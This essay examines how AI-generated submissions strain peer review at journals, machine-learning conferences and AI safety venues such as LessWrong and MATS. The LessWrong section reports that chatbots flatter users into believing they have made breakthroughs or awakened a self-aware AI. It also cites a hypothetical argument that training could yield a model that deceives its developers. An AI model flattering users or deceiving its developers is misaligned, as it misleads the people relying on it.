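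Suppose a journal's reviewers are careful, so a strong paper has an 80% chance of acceptance and a middling one has a 10% chance. A researcher with a middling paper sends it to a less selective journal instead. If reviewers become overworked, or editors have to ask people who know less about the subject, reviews become less accurate and the chances change to 60% and 25%. The researcher now has reason to submit the middling paper to the more selective journal, which gives its reviewers more work and makes their reviews even less accurate.

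Authors as a group then lose, because the journal still has the same number of places. Suppose 100 authors could submit to a journal with 20 places. Each place is worth 5 to the author who gets it, and every author who submits gives up 1. If 40 authors submit, together they gain 100 and give up 40. If 60 submit, they still gain 100 but give up 60. Authors with strong papers are also less likely to be accepted, and they more often have to start again at another journal.

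Bergstrom and Gross show that when authors know exactly how good their papers are and can keep submitting to many similar journals, only those with the best papers submit, and all of those papers are eventually published. But the journals have to reject many of them along the way, because frequent rejection deters everyone else from submitting. Each rejection uses up reviewers' time and delays a good paper that some journal will later accept.

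These losses are a form of crowding out rather than adverse selection. Nobody in the model submits junk, and the strongest authors are the last to stop submitting, whereas in Akerlof's market the owners of the best cars leave first. Bergstrom and Gross think the cycle is unlikely to continue until every author submits every paper. The cycle can still prolong a temporary surge, because the surge makes reviews less accurate, which encourages another round of hopeful submissions.

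Their model covers what happens when submitting takes less effort, though it doesn't include AI-written papers. If AI halved the effort in the example, authors would need only a 10% chance of success to submit, instead of 20%, and the cycle would add further submissions. Authors might still be better off overall, since each failed attempt would also take less effort.

The link between heavier workloads and less accurate reviews has the least evidence. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of recent reviews show some use of AI. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same paper. They found no sign that these reviews changed which papers the journal rejected, perhaps because editors ignored them or relied on the other reviewers. The editors' extra effort may hide a loss of accuracy that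 would appear at a journal with fewer people.

AI-made papers may also be harder to review than ordinary ones. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study with data and code. The studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that reading such a paper without checking its data or code may reveal little about whether it is sound.

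More desk rejection can slow the cycle. In Bergstrom and Gross's simulations of a single journal, it helps authors, readers and reviewers if the editor's quick judgement is reasonably accurate. But real journals share reviewers. A journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets all the benefit of the review, while every journal in the field loses some of the reviewer's time, so each journal has a reason to desk reject too few papers.

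Bergstrom and Gross suspect that if only one journal made submission more demanding, it would cause adverse selection. Researchers with the best papers would probably be accepted anyway, so they gain little from having fewer competitors and might go to a less demanding journal, while those with weaker papers gain more and might come instead. The conjecture hasn't been worked out formally, but it gives journals a reason to keep submission easy even when they are overwhelmed.

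### Refusing whole types of paper

Some journals have stopped considering particular kinds of paper. Many sections of Frontiers journals reject analyses of public databases unless the authors confirm the result with separate data or an experiment. In 2025, the open-access publishers Frontiers and PLOS also tightened their rules for papers based on public health datasets such as NHANES. Other journals limit how many papers each author may submit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) describes one such cap at a public administration journal.

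Editors have two good reasons to restrict papers by type. They can recognise a database paper from its abstract in seconds, whereas deciding whether its result is a fluke may require a statistician. The rules also target work that mills can produce in bulk, because another analysis of the same public file is much easier to fake or automate than a separate experiment or group of patients.

Among the depression papers that Suchak and colleagues examined, a blanket refusal would have removed 15 links that failed their correction and 13 that passed. The links that passed aren't necessarily important or causal, but the rule would have turned away much more than chance findings. Researchers who can't afford their own experiments have the most to lose, because public datasets exist partly for them. Requiring researchers to confirm results elsewhere is fairer than a ban, but it still favours those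 who can afford a laboratory or already have access to patients.

Scrutinising authors by country is harder to defend. *Anaesthesia*, a British medical journal, began in 2019 to request individual patients' data for every trial submitted from certain countries, including China, Egypt and India, after its editor John Carlisle had been finding fabricated trials. In 2021 Carlisle reported that he had found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had patients' records, compared with 2% of the others.

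Part of that difference arose because editors also asked for records when a trial looked suspicious. But the difference still suggests that ordinary checks miss most fabrication, whichever country it comes from. A journal that examines only some countries' records will mostly find fraud in those countries, which then seems to justify examining them again. Carlisle concluded that editors should check patients' records for every trial. That would mean more work for editors, but an honest researcher in Cairo would face the same demand as one in London.

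Paper mill activity is concentrated geographically. In the NHANES study, authors in China led 292 of the 316 papers published since 2021, and in the cancer study the model flagged about 36% of papers from Chinese institutions. Even if every flag were correct, almost two thirds of those papers would be genuine, so an editor who distrusted them all would be wrong about most of them.

Authors outside English-speaking countries already fare worse, even without any formal rule. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside those countries were desk-rejected at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after allowing for AI use, readability, the editor and the date. The gap may reflect the papers' topics or methods rather than prejudice, and using AI did not narrow it. Extra scrutiny based on country would make review even harder to get for the authors who already have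 the most trouble getting it.

There is no good count of the honest authors these restrictions have turned away. A fall in submissions would also be a poor measure of the harm. Bichler and Gopal show that a journal can receive fewer genuine papers under a better policy and still encourage more substantive research overall, for instance if it stops rewarding polish. Journals could learn more by sending reviewers a random sample of the papers they refuse because of their type, to see how many would have been accepted.

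## Machine-learning conferences: ICLR, NeurIPS and limits on authors

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences publish mainly in journals. They submit full papers by a fixed deadline, about three other researchers review each one, and an area chair weighs the reviews. Authors get a decision in about three months, which suits a field that changes quickly. The best-known general conferences are ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Much technical AI safety research is also published there, including work on interpretability, which studies how models work internally.

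A conference acceptance is also a credential. Reiter (2026), in *what is the purpose of acl conferences*, notes that many people are told they need a certain number of papers at good conferences to start or finish a doctorate, get a job or win promotion. Reiter suspects that this explains much of the growth in submissions to language-technology conferences, and sees no reason to review a paper unpaid if its main purpose is to improve somebody's CV. If many reviewers agree, conferences will lose reviewers while submissions are rising fast.

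### More than 42,000 papers for one conference

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). ICLR has grown even faster. It received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026). *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) gives a total of 42,632 for the 2027 meeting, based on a public count from 6 November of 40,458 reviewed papers, 1,682 desk rejections and 492 withdrawals.

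*Nature* had reported that the total was likely to exceed 60,000. Some people may have registered an abstract and never uploaded a paper, or ICLR may have removed papers that the public count does not include. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) describes authors who consider the process unfair and organisers who say that an influx of poorly written AI-generated work made some culling necessary.

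AI is only one cause of the reviewer shortage. ICLR's programme chairs, who run the review process, point out that much of the field's growth came before AI could help much with research. In a fast-growing field, newcomers outnumber the experts who can judge their work, so reviewers would be scarce even if every paper were honest.

### Papers that bring no reviewer

Conferences use reciprocal reviewing, which requires authors to review other people's submissions, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. At ICLR, each paper must have at least one qualified author who registers to review three papers, which is about the number of reviews a paper receives. Anyone who is an author on three or more papers must review at least six. Authors qualify if they have had a paper accepted at one of 25 listed conferences and journals.

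If none of a paper's authors qualifies to review, ICLR exempts the paper, and authors on other papers have to review it. That is a reasonable way to support a newcomer with one paper, but a newcomer who uses AI to write ten papers adds about 30 reviews to other people's work and does none in return.

Reciprocal reviewing also makes authors depend on their co-authors' conduct. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken its rules on using AI. A student who had done nothing wrong could lose the year's best chance at publication because a co-author had used a chatbot for a review. *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) says that in cases of abuse, such as submitting AI slop, ICML may reject every paper that shares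 an author with the offending one, even if that author did not know about the abuse.

The rules on AI seem to affect decisions less. ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy allowing limited AI assistance. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) found almost no difference in scores or final decisions between the two policies. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey said they had used AI anyway, which would have made any difference harder to detect.

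### ICLR's limits for 2027

ICLR introduced two limits for its 2027 meeting. An author may appear on at most 20 papers, and on at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

The 20-paper limit affects hardly anyone directly. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs think 20 is far more papers than one person can meaningfully contribute to, but they didn't want to punish junior researchers whose supervisors add their names to every paper. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has a similar limit of 25.

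The larger limit, 20 papers, mainly supports the newcomer rule. A newcomer with five papers can avoid that rule by adding a qualified researcher to four of them, and the chairs admit that this encourages "gift authorships" for people who did none of the work. The 20-paper limit restricts how many papers each qualified researcher can be added to.

ICLR's definition of a newcomer includes some experienced researchers. A neuroscientist with twenty years of publications counts as new if none appeared at a listed venue, and so does an AI safety researcher who has published only preprints and forum posts. The chairs also mention junior researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. Each of these researchers can submit one paper, and must find a qualified co-author for any others or send them elsewhere.

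After authors register their abstracts, ICLR warns those who are over a limit. If they don't withdraw enough papers by the final deadline, it rejects the excess at random. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) used 11 years of ICLR data to show that choosing which papers to reject more carefully could avoid up to 19% of the rejections that such limits cause. If two authors are each one paper over the limit and share a paper, rejecting that paper brings both within it, but a random choice may reject two papers instead.

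### How many good papers the newcomer rule affects

The chairs found that about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the programme committee, which includes the reviewers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. About 40% of the papers with no author on the committee had an author who had submitted more than one such paper. The chairs also said that many of these papers were excellent.

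Combining these shares with ICLR's totals gives a rough estimate of how many papers are at stake.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with no author on the committee | 20% of 19,525 | about 3,900 |
| Those that went to full review | 75% of 3,900 | about 2,930 |
| Acceptance rate for all other papers | 5,355 acceptances ÷ (15,620 + half of 2,930) | about 31% |
| Acceptance rate for this group | Half of 31% | about 16% |
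| Accepted papers from this group | 16% of 2,930 | about 460 |
| Papers with an author who submitted several of them | 40% of 3,900 | about 1,560 |
| Papers over the limit | Half to two thirds of 1,560 | about 780 to 1,040 |

The third row counts each reviewed paper in the group as half a paper because it was half as likely to be accepted. The last row assumes that each affected author had two or three such papers and could keep one.

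About 460 accepted papers, or 9% of the programme, came from teams with no one on the committee. The newcomer rule would not have affected most of this group, but 4% to 5% of all submissions would have been over its limit. If those papers were as good as the rest of the group, 90 to 120 of them would have been accepted. The real loss would probably be smaller, since authors who can submit only one paper will usually choose their best.

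These figures are approximate. A quarter of 3,900 is about 980, but ICLR reports only 779 desk rejections in total, so the chairs must have counted from a different set of submissions. If all 779 were in this group, about 490 of its papers were accepted. If the chairs left withdrawn papers out of their acceptance rates, and authors in this group withdrew more often than others, the number accepted could be below 400. The group also differs slightly from the one the rule targets, because some authors may have been qualified to review but not served.

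The rule would also have saved only 3% to 4% of ICLR's reviews, since a quarter of these papers never reached a reviewer. The chairs expected the share of papers without a reviewer to be much higher for 2027. If it doubled to 40% and nothing else changed, the rule would affect 8% to 11% of submissions, which is still small compared with the growth in total submissions, which more than doubled.

### Simulating the limits

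Arbuzov and colleagues tested the limits in a simulation based on two NeurIPS experiments. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent some submissions to two independent committees. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. If both had picked a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three quarters of the first committee's picks.

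In the simulation, each paper has a quality drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each review measures that quality with a random error. "Quality" here means whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, which could include a shared mistake. In 2014 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If *v* is the variance of one review's error, the averages of three reviews by separate committees should have a correlation of 1 ÷ (1 + *v*/3). Setting this equal to 0.55 gives *v* = 2.45, so the error in a single review has about two and a half times the variance of quality. The simulated committees then agree on 50.5% of accepted papers, close to the 50% and 49% in the real experiments.

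To study limits, Arbuzov and colleagues added authors who differ in ability and ran the conference three times so that some would earn an acceptance. They compared ICLR's newcomer rule with two stricter rules that ICLR hasn't adopted.

| Rule | Papers blocked | Expert hours per paper written | Best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 6.0 | 91% | – |
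| ICLR's newcomer rule | 3.6% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 9.8% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24.4% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

The newcomer rule blocks few papers because every author may still submit one, and any further paper is exempt if it has one qualified co-author. The rule saves only about 4% of reviewing hours, which is consistent with the estimate from ICLR's figures. The newest authors make up 29% of the simulated authors but lead 76% of the blocked papers. None of them has had time to earn an acceptance, so their further papers are exempt only if a co-author qualifies.

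The simulated rule also does not improve the programme. Reviews are so noisy that a past acceptance is weak evidence of an author's ability. Authors with one are only a tenth of a standard deviation better than those without, and the blocked papers are as good on average as those that remain.

ICLR's figures contradict that last result. In the simulation, newcomers are as able as everyone else and nobody submits junk. At ICLR, papers with no committee member among their authors were accepted half as often as the rest. On the simulation's scale, a fall from 31% to 16% implies that their average quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Reviewers don't see authors' names, so prejudice against unknown people probably explains little of the gap, though newcomers may be less familiar with how the field expects a paper to look. The real rule therefore probably removes weaker papers than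 the simulated one does. It may also deter people from mass-producing papers, which the simulation can't show.

Limiting every lead author to two papers saves much more time and treats newcomers no worse than others. But it blocks about 6% of the best papers, and it works only if authors can tell which of their own papers are best.

### Ranking summaries before reviewing papers

Arbuzov and colleagues recommend changing how conferences judge papers instead of limiting who can submit. An AI system would first check papers for clarity and basic errors and turn back the 20% that seem least ready. It would then draft a short summary of each remaining paper in a fixed format, which the authors would correct. People who submitted other papers would rank these summaries in sets of ten, with 20 people ranking each paper. Only the top 30% of submissions would get three full reviews.

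For every 1,000 submissions, this takes 1,600 one-hour rankings and 900 two-hour reviews, or 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6. In the simulation, papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10% are accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% under the current system.

The result depends on three untested assumptions: that ranking a summary reveals as much about a paper as reading all of it, that ordinary authors judge as well as today's reviewers, and that the AI check is as reliable as one full review. The advantage remains despite fairly large errors in each. If rankings are three times as noisy as assumed, 85.8% of those papers still get in. Authors' judgements would have to be about six times as noisy for the system to do no better than the current one.

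Junk submissions are a more serious problem for the proposal because the simulation doesn't include any. Each submission has to supply one author as a reader, published or not. This would discourage mass submission if senders did the reading themselves, since ten papers would mean 34 hours of work. But someone who has a model write ten papers can have it do the rankings too, and ICML's survey shows how readily even qualified reviewers ignore a ban on using AI. Model-drafted summaries could also make empty papers look as promising as good ones, much as AI did with cover letters on Freelancer.com.

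Under this system, honest newcomers could submit as many papers as anyone else, but about 70% of submissions would get no written review. Newcomers without experienced colleagues probably have the most to learn from written reviews.

### What an ICLR acceptance now indicates

In their second paper, Arbuzov and colleagues applied the same model to the public ratings ICLR reviewers gave before authors replied. They estimated how closely two reviews of the same paper agree, then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings.

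| ICLR meeting | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Papers in the top 10% that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

If the model is right, the risk that an excellent paper is rejected has almost doubled since 2023, and good work is being crowded out by misjudgement rather than delay. But the last two columns are simulated, and ICLR hadn't announced its real decisions for 2027 by early December. Area chairs also consider the content of reviews and authors' replies, which could correct some errors.

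Most of the deterioration between 2026 and 2027 came from changes in how ICLR collected reviews. Papers had 3.1 reviews on average instead of about 3.9, and reviewers chose from four ratings instead of six. With so few possible averages, about a fifth of simulated papers tie at the cutoff. These changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points by which the fourth column fell. Restoring the missing reviews would take researchers about 50 working years, on top of the 188 the first round took, and would recover less than half of the loss.

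The earlier decline is more relevant to adverse selection. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but the papers became harder to tell apart. "Clear accept" ratings fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and more papers scored just below the acceptance threshold. Akerlof's argument predicts such a decline in the share of excellent papers if the best authors leave.

The number of highly rated papers rose, though, from roughly 1,000 in 2023 to roughly 1,500 in 2025. These papers had an average rating of at least 6, which means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Their share fell from 21% to 13%, but the total number of papers more than doubled. There is no sign that people writing highly rated papers were leaving overall, but the ratings can't show how much of the extra work came from AI, or whether particular authors stopped submitting.

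### Detecting AI or finding mistakes

Conferences differ over whether to reject papers for being AI-written or only for errors that AI causes. NeurIPS used the AI detector Pangram to enforce the AI-use policy of its 2026 position paper track. It announced that it would desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track's total, and request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. The organisers checked the detector's accuracy beforehand, but its results don't show whether an argument is sound or whether the author believes it.

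In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers needed a closer look, and required concrete evidence, such as invented references, before rejecting a paper. Its software for finding invented references often made mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. This protects honest authors better but takes more time, which conferences are short of.

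*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contained blank placeholders or notes describing the results as simulated or predicted. Some notes included a reminder to replace the numbers with real measurements before submission. Shah cautions that such notes don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

Correct but pointless papers are harder to deal with. The chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, have complained about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", their names for AI-made theory and interpretability papers. ICLR's chairs cite the complaint when they argue that AI systems seem to choose poor research questions even when their results are right. An expert still has to judge whether a result matters, because checking proofs and references doesn't show that. Honest researchers who do careful interpretability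 work may face more suspicion because their field has become easy to imitate.

### TMLR's quotas and author interviews

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with close ties to these conferences, takes submissions all year. At its launch in 2022, TMLR estimated that its 1,500 reviewers could handle 150 submissions a month, because it strictly limits how many papers each person reviews. It planned to close temporarily if it received more. By 2024 it was receiving about 150 a month, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024), though its pool of reviewers had also grown, to about 2,000.

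In June 2026, with submissions rising quickly, TMLR introduced an annual quota for each author, which gives people more freedom over when they submit than arXiv's monthly limit does. In July, TMLR also began adding one AI-generated review to the usual human reviews of each paper. The AI-generated review assesses only whether the work is sound.

In August, Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, also invited authors to discuss ten papers that were heading for desk rejection. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that one paper's authors withdrew it, another author was too busy and a third didn't turn up. Shah met authors from the other seven papers. Most couldn't answer questions about their own work, and those behind three papers struggled even with basic ones, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. TMLR rejected all ten.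 Since Shah chose papers that already looked bad, the results don't show how common such authors are among all submissions.

TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains that, from January 2027, some papers will go to full review only after their authors pass an automated interview. The software, greCAPTCHA, writes questions based on the paper and the author's stated contribution. Someone who used AI throughout but checked and understood the work should pass, so the test comes closer than an AI detector to separating honest contributors from people who send junk.

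*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) reports a supervised test of 31 researchers, which compared their answers about papers they had written with their answers about papers they hadn't. A randomly chosen score for a researcher's own paper was higher than one for someone else's paper about 90% of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a pass mark halfway between their averages would fail about 18% of genuine authors. A lower mark would fail fewer, but let through more people who don't understand their papers. It may also be harder to distinguish authors who checked a model's work from those who only skimmed it than to distinguish authors from non-authors, as the study did.

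TMLR's other changes could make things harder for newcomers. It will expect much more ambitious projects than it did a year or two ago because AI lets people do more with the same effort. This higher standard disadvantages authors who can't afford the best models or enough computing power. TMLR will also relax its anonymity rules so that authors can submit public demonstrations of their work. Reviewers will then know more often who wrote a paper, and in the experiment that Kuhle cites, that knowledge put the junior author at a disadvantage.

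## AI safety research: forums, fellowships and grants open to outsiders

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of them publish mainly on internet forums. People with no position in the field can post on these forums, apply for a fellowship or ask a funder for a grant. In each case, a few specialists must judge work or plans from strangers.

### How outsiders get in

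LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI where anyone can open an account. A staff member reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, according to LessWrong's *New Rejected Content Section*. The Alignment Forum, which shares LessWrong's software and database, is more restricted. Its members can promote LessWrong posts there, but anything non-members submit directly has to go through review, according to its *Welcome and FAQ*.

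*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for new users, says that unknown writers make a name for themselves on LessWrong all the time, but gives no examples. The Alignment Forum was harder to enter even before generative AI. According to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability applied twice in 2020 and never got an answer. A co-author who was a member then contacted a moderator, who suggested posting on LessWrong first. The student and co-author decided to use the co-author's account instead. Without a member as co-author, the student would have had to post on LessWrong and hope a member noticed.

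MATS, a 12-week research fellowship, gives outsiders direct contact with specialists by placing them with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. In summer 2026 each fellow received $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and housing. MATS says it welcomes talented people whom traditional routes may overlook. It also says three quarters of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field, but that figure doesn't show how many lacked credentials when they applied.

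Grant proposals are in one respect harder to judge than finished work, because they describe research that nobody has done yet. Funders with open calls have to assess the plan and the person, so an applicant's track record matters even more.

### Chatbots send people to LessWrong

LessWrong had too many newcomers before AI-written posts became its main problem. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* explains that the forum's moderators decided to raise their standards in 2023 because many new users were interested in discussing AI but not in the forum's way of reasoning.

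In July 2025 the moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were posting about an "emergent, recursive process" they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted the chatbot to play a self-aware AI. A colleague counted an average of about 8 a day in the previous month, up from less than one. Raemon had the impression that moderators reviewed about 30 new users each morning and rejected more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the lower count. Backlogs on some days may explain part of the difference.

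Chatbots also seem to have directed these people to LessWrong. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and all of them suggested the site.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* was written at Raemon's request to talk people out of such beliefs. It explains that companies train chatbots partly on which replies people like. A model can infer from someone's wording that they hope to be a serious researcher on the verge of a breakthrough, and it will reply as that researcher's assistant might in a film. It will sound enthusiastic whether or not the idea is good. Asking for brutal honesty doesn't help much, because the model then criticises good and bad ideas alike.

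Many of these authors are therefore sincere. Threatening to punish dishonesty won't deter them, but persuading them to test their work might. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) asks readers to check their ideas before approaching anyone, and points out that far more people have been fooled than have made a real discovery.

By about March 2026, Raemon was seeing far fewer posts about awakened chatbots. Instead, people were reporting months of experiments with ChatGPT, such as disabling parts of a model to see how its behaviour changed. These reports sounded plausible at first but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. Many contributors said openly that they weren't experts and had made a good-faith effort to check their work. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate. Raemon expected such posts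 to become even harder to judge within a year.

### LessWrong's rules on AI text

According to Gwern's *LLM acceptable use policy*, LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI writing on 24 March 2025. Authors could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for every statement. The policy suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word essay. In a later note, LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text.

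The 2025 policy also told authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice this amounted to a ban. When LessWrong revised the policy in 2026, it admitted that moderators had enforced the ban fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. Authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. They may still use AI for research, code and light editing. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. This now applies to established users too, and moderators have lowered the score that triggers a rejection.

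LessWrong's reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. Readers learn about an author's judgement when the author writes that a result surprised them or that they are confident in a claim, but not if a model wrote the sentence. In that case, readers also can't usefully ask the author why they believe the claim.

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that he often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it up and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several popular posts as AI-written. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged them. They also offered to look at borderline posts before publication. A newcomer who worked the same way would break the rule for first posts and have no popular posts to point to.

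LessWrong tells some newcomers whose posts it rejects that they can appeal by convincing a moderator that they are a real person, although it may still refuse the post. In a stricter notice, it warns people who develop ideas about AI, physics or philosophy through long conversations with chatbots that it will most likely never approve their posts on those topics. This probably saves moderators a lot of time, but it means they judge an author's future work by how the author produced the last piece.

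Writers whose first language isn't English are again at a disadvantage. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* tells them that readers now forgive broken English more easily than a chatbot's style, and that translating their work with a model is probably a bad idea. Its reasoning closely resembles Akerlof's argument. A paper written with a chatbot reads the same whether its idea is valuable or worthless, and experienced readers have seen so many worthless ones that they stop reading at the first signs of AI. Honest authors can avoid this by writing the text themselves. LessWrong's rule works only while moderators can recognise AI text, and one reply to the 2025 policy predicted that they soon wouldn't be able to.

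The EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss AI safety among other causes, has used the detector Pangram to label AI-generated posts. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* argues for a ban, because such posts take up readers' time and make them less likely to notice a newcomer's good idea. A wrongly flagged author still has some chance of being read if posts are labelled rather than banned, but readers then have to sort through the posts themselves.

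### How MATS screens its applicants

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, roughly twice as many as three cohorts earlier. About 120 of them, or 5.5%, received offers, according to an unsigned analysis by MATS (2026). A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on their research, technical and personal skills. According to the summary, about 600 of the highest scorers advanced, but MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people at the final stage, where teams of mentors ranked the applicants they wanted.

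The model also advised on which applicants suited which team. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* found that it had recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom teams went on to rank. This figure covers only people who reached the final stage, so it leaves out any strong applicants whom the first screen rejected before a team could rank them. The model was also very lenient, since teams ranked only 3.0% of the applicants it recommended to them.

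Applications are a poor guide to how well fellows later perform. In three earlier MATS cohorts, applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, perhaps partly because mentors rate only the people MATS admits. If nearly all of those people did well on the test, the small differences between their scores would be of little use in predicting their ratings, even if the test had kept out many weak programmers.

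References from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type, and the analysis recommends making them more visible to reviewers. It also found that these references predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly and added little to the information in the rest of the application. Giving them more weight would therefore help applicants with contacts in the field without adding much to what reviewers know about ability.

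AI-written text was common in the applications. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants it checked. In one widely answered question, applicants explained the reasoning behind their choices:

| Pangram's result for this answer | Applicants | Share ranked by at least one team |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1,546 | 9.7% |
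| AI-generated | 430 | 5.1% |

Reviewers may have marked flagged applicants down, or the flagged applications may have been weaker. Teams still ranked about 22 of the 430 flagged applicants, so rejecting everyone whose answer Pangram flagged would have removed about one in eight of the ranked applicants in the table. The analysis recommends telling applicants clearly what AI use is allowed, which would be fairer than a penalty they don't know about.

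### Why a safety argument takes so long to check

Some AI safety arguments can't be tested the way a programmer can try to trigger a reported security flaw, or checked line by line like a mathematical proof. For example, a stranger might argue that a certain way of training AI will eventually produce a model that deceives its developers, when no such model exists yet. A specialist then has to judge whether the assumptions are plausible, whether somebody has already answered the argument, and whether it would matter if it were true, and two specialists may well disagree.

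Few people can judge AI safety posts well, and most of them have their own research to do, so they rely on signs such as who wrote a post and who recommended it. A commenter on Raemon's post asked why LessWrong would want a heavily AI-assisted post from a junior MATS fellow but not from an outsider. One possible answer is that the fellow has probably discussed the work with a mentor.

LessWrong advises rejected authors to send something short that focuses on their strongest argument. This takes an honest newcomer little effort and can cut reading time from an hour to a few minutes. It also removes the advantage of writing at length, which takes no effort with AI.

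Another commenter worried about students, whose weaker work LessWrong has accepted because they learn from feedback. AI-generated posts may soon be as good as students' posts or better. Moderators who judged only quality would then have to either accept many posts whose authors learn nothing or reject the students too. The commenter suggested a separate channel for students, though moderators would still have to identify them.

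### Weighing a missed warning against wasted hours

Moderators can err by rejecting a sound warning from an unknown author or by passing on an empty one, which wastes a specialist's time. *LW moderation* (2023) treats moderation as a choice between accepting and rejecting, and concludes that the right standard depends on how many new people are arriving.

Suppose 1,000 strangers each send one post, and five of the posts contain a sound warning that nobody else has noticed. A specialist spends two hours on each post that moderators let through. Strict moderators let through two of the warnings and 50 empty posts, which take the specialist 104 hours. Lenient moderators let through four warnings and 300 empty posts, which take 608 hours. The lenient moderators therefore find two more warnings, and each takes an extra 252 hours, or about six weeks of a specialist's work. That is well worth it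 if the warning could prevent a serious accident.

The calculation changes in different ways depending on what AI or public interest does to the pool:

| Change | Hours per extra warning found | Total hours if moderators are lenient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 608 |
| Twice as many empty posts | 502 | 1,208 |
| Twice as many posts of every kind | 252 | 1,216 |
| Same number of posts, but strict moderators now let through 100 empty ones and lenient moderators 450 | 352 | 908 |

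Chatbots that persuade people they have made a discovery have the effect shown in the second row. Wider interest in AI safety is closer to the third, since it also brings in capable people. The surge of public concern in autumn 2026 and better-paid fellowships could each increase the number of applicants in this way, even if none of them used AI. Recruiting more specialists would then work well, because they would find as many warnings in each extra hour as before. The last row resembles the case of the plausible experiments that divided LessWrong's moderators, where better ways of checking would help more than extra readers.

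How much a missed warning matters depends on whether someone else would raise it. If three researchers are likely to publish the same point within a month, rejecting a stranger's version does little harm, though it is unfair to the stranger. The worst loss would be a warning based on something only its author knows. LessWrong makes an exception for a rare case of this kind, allowing an AI agent to post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future.

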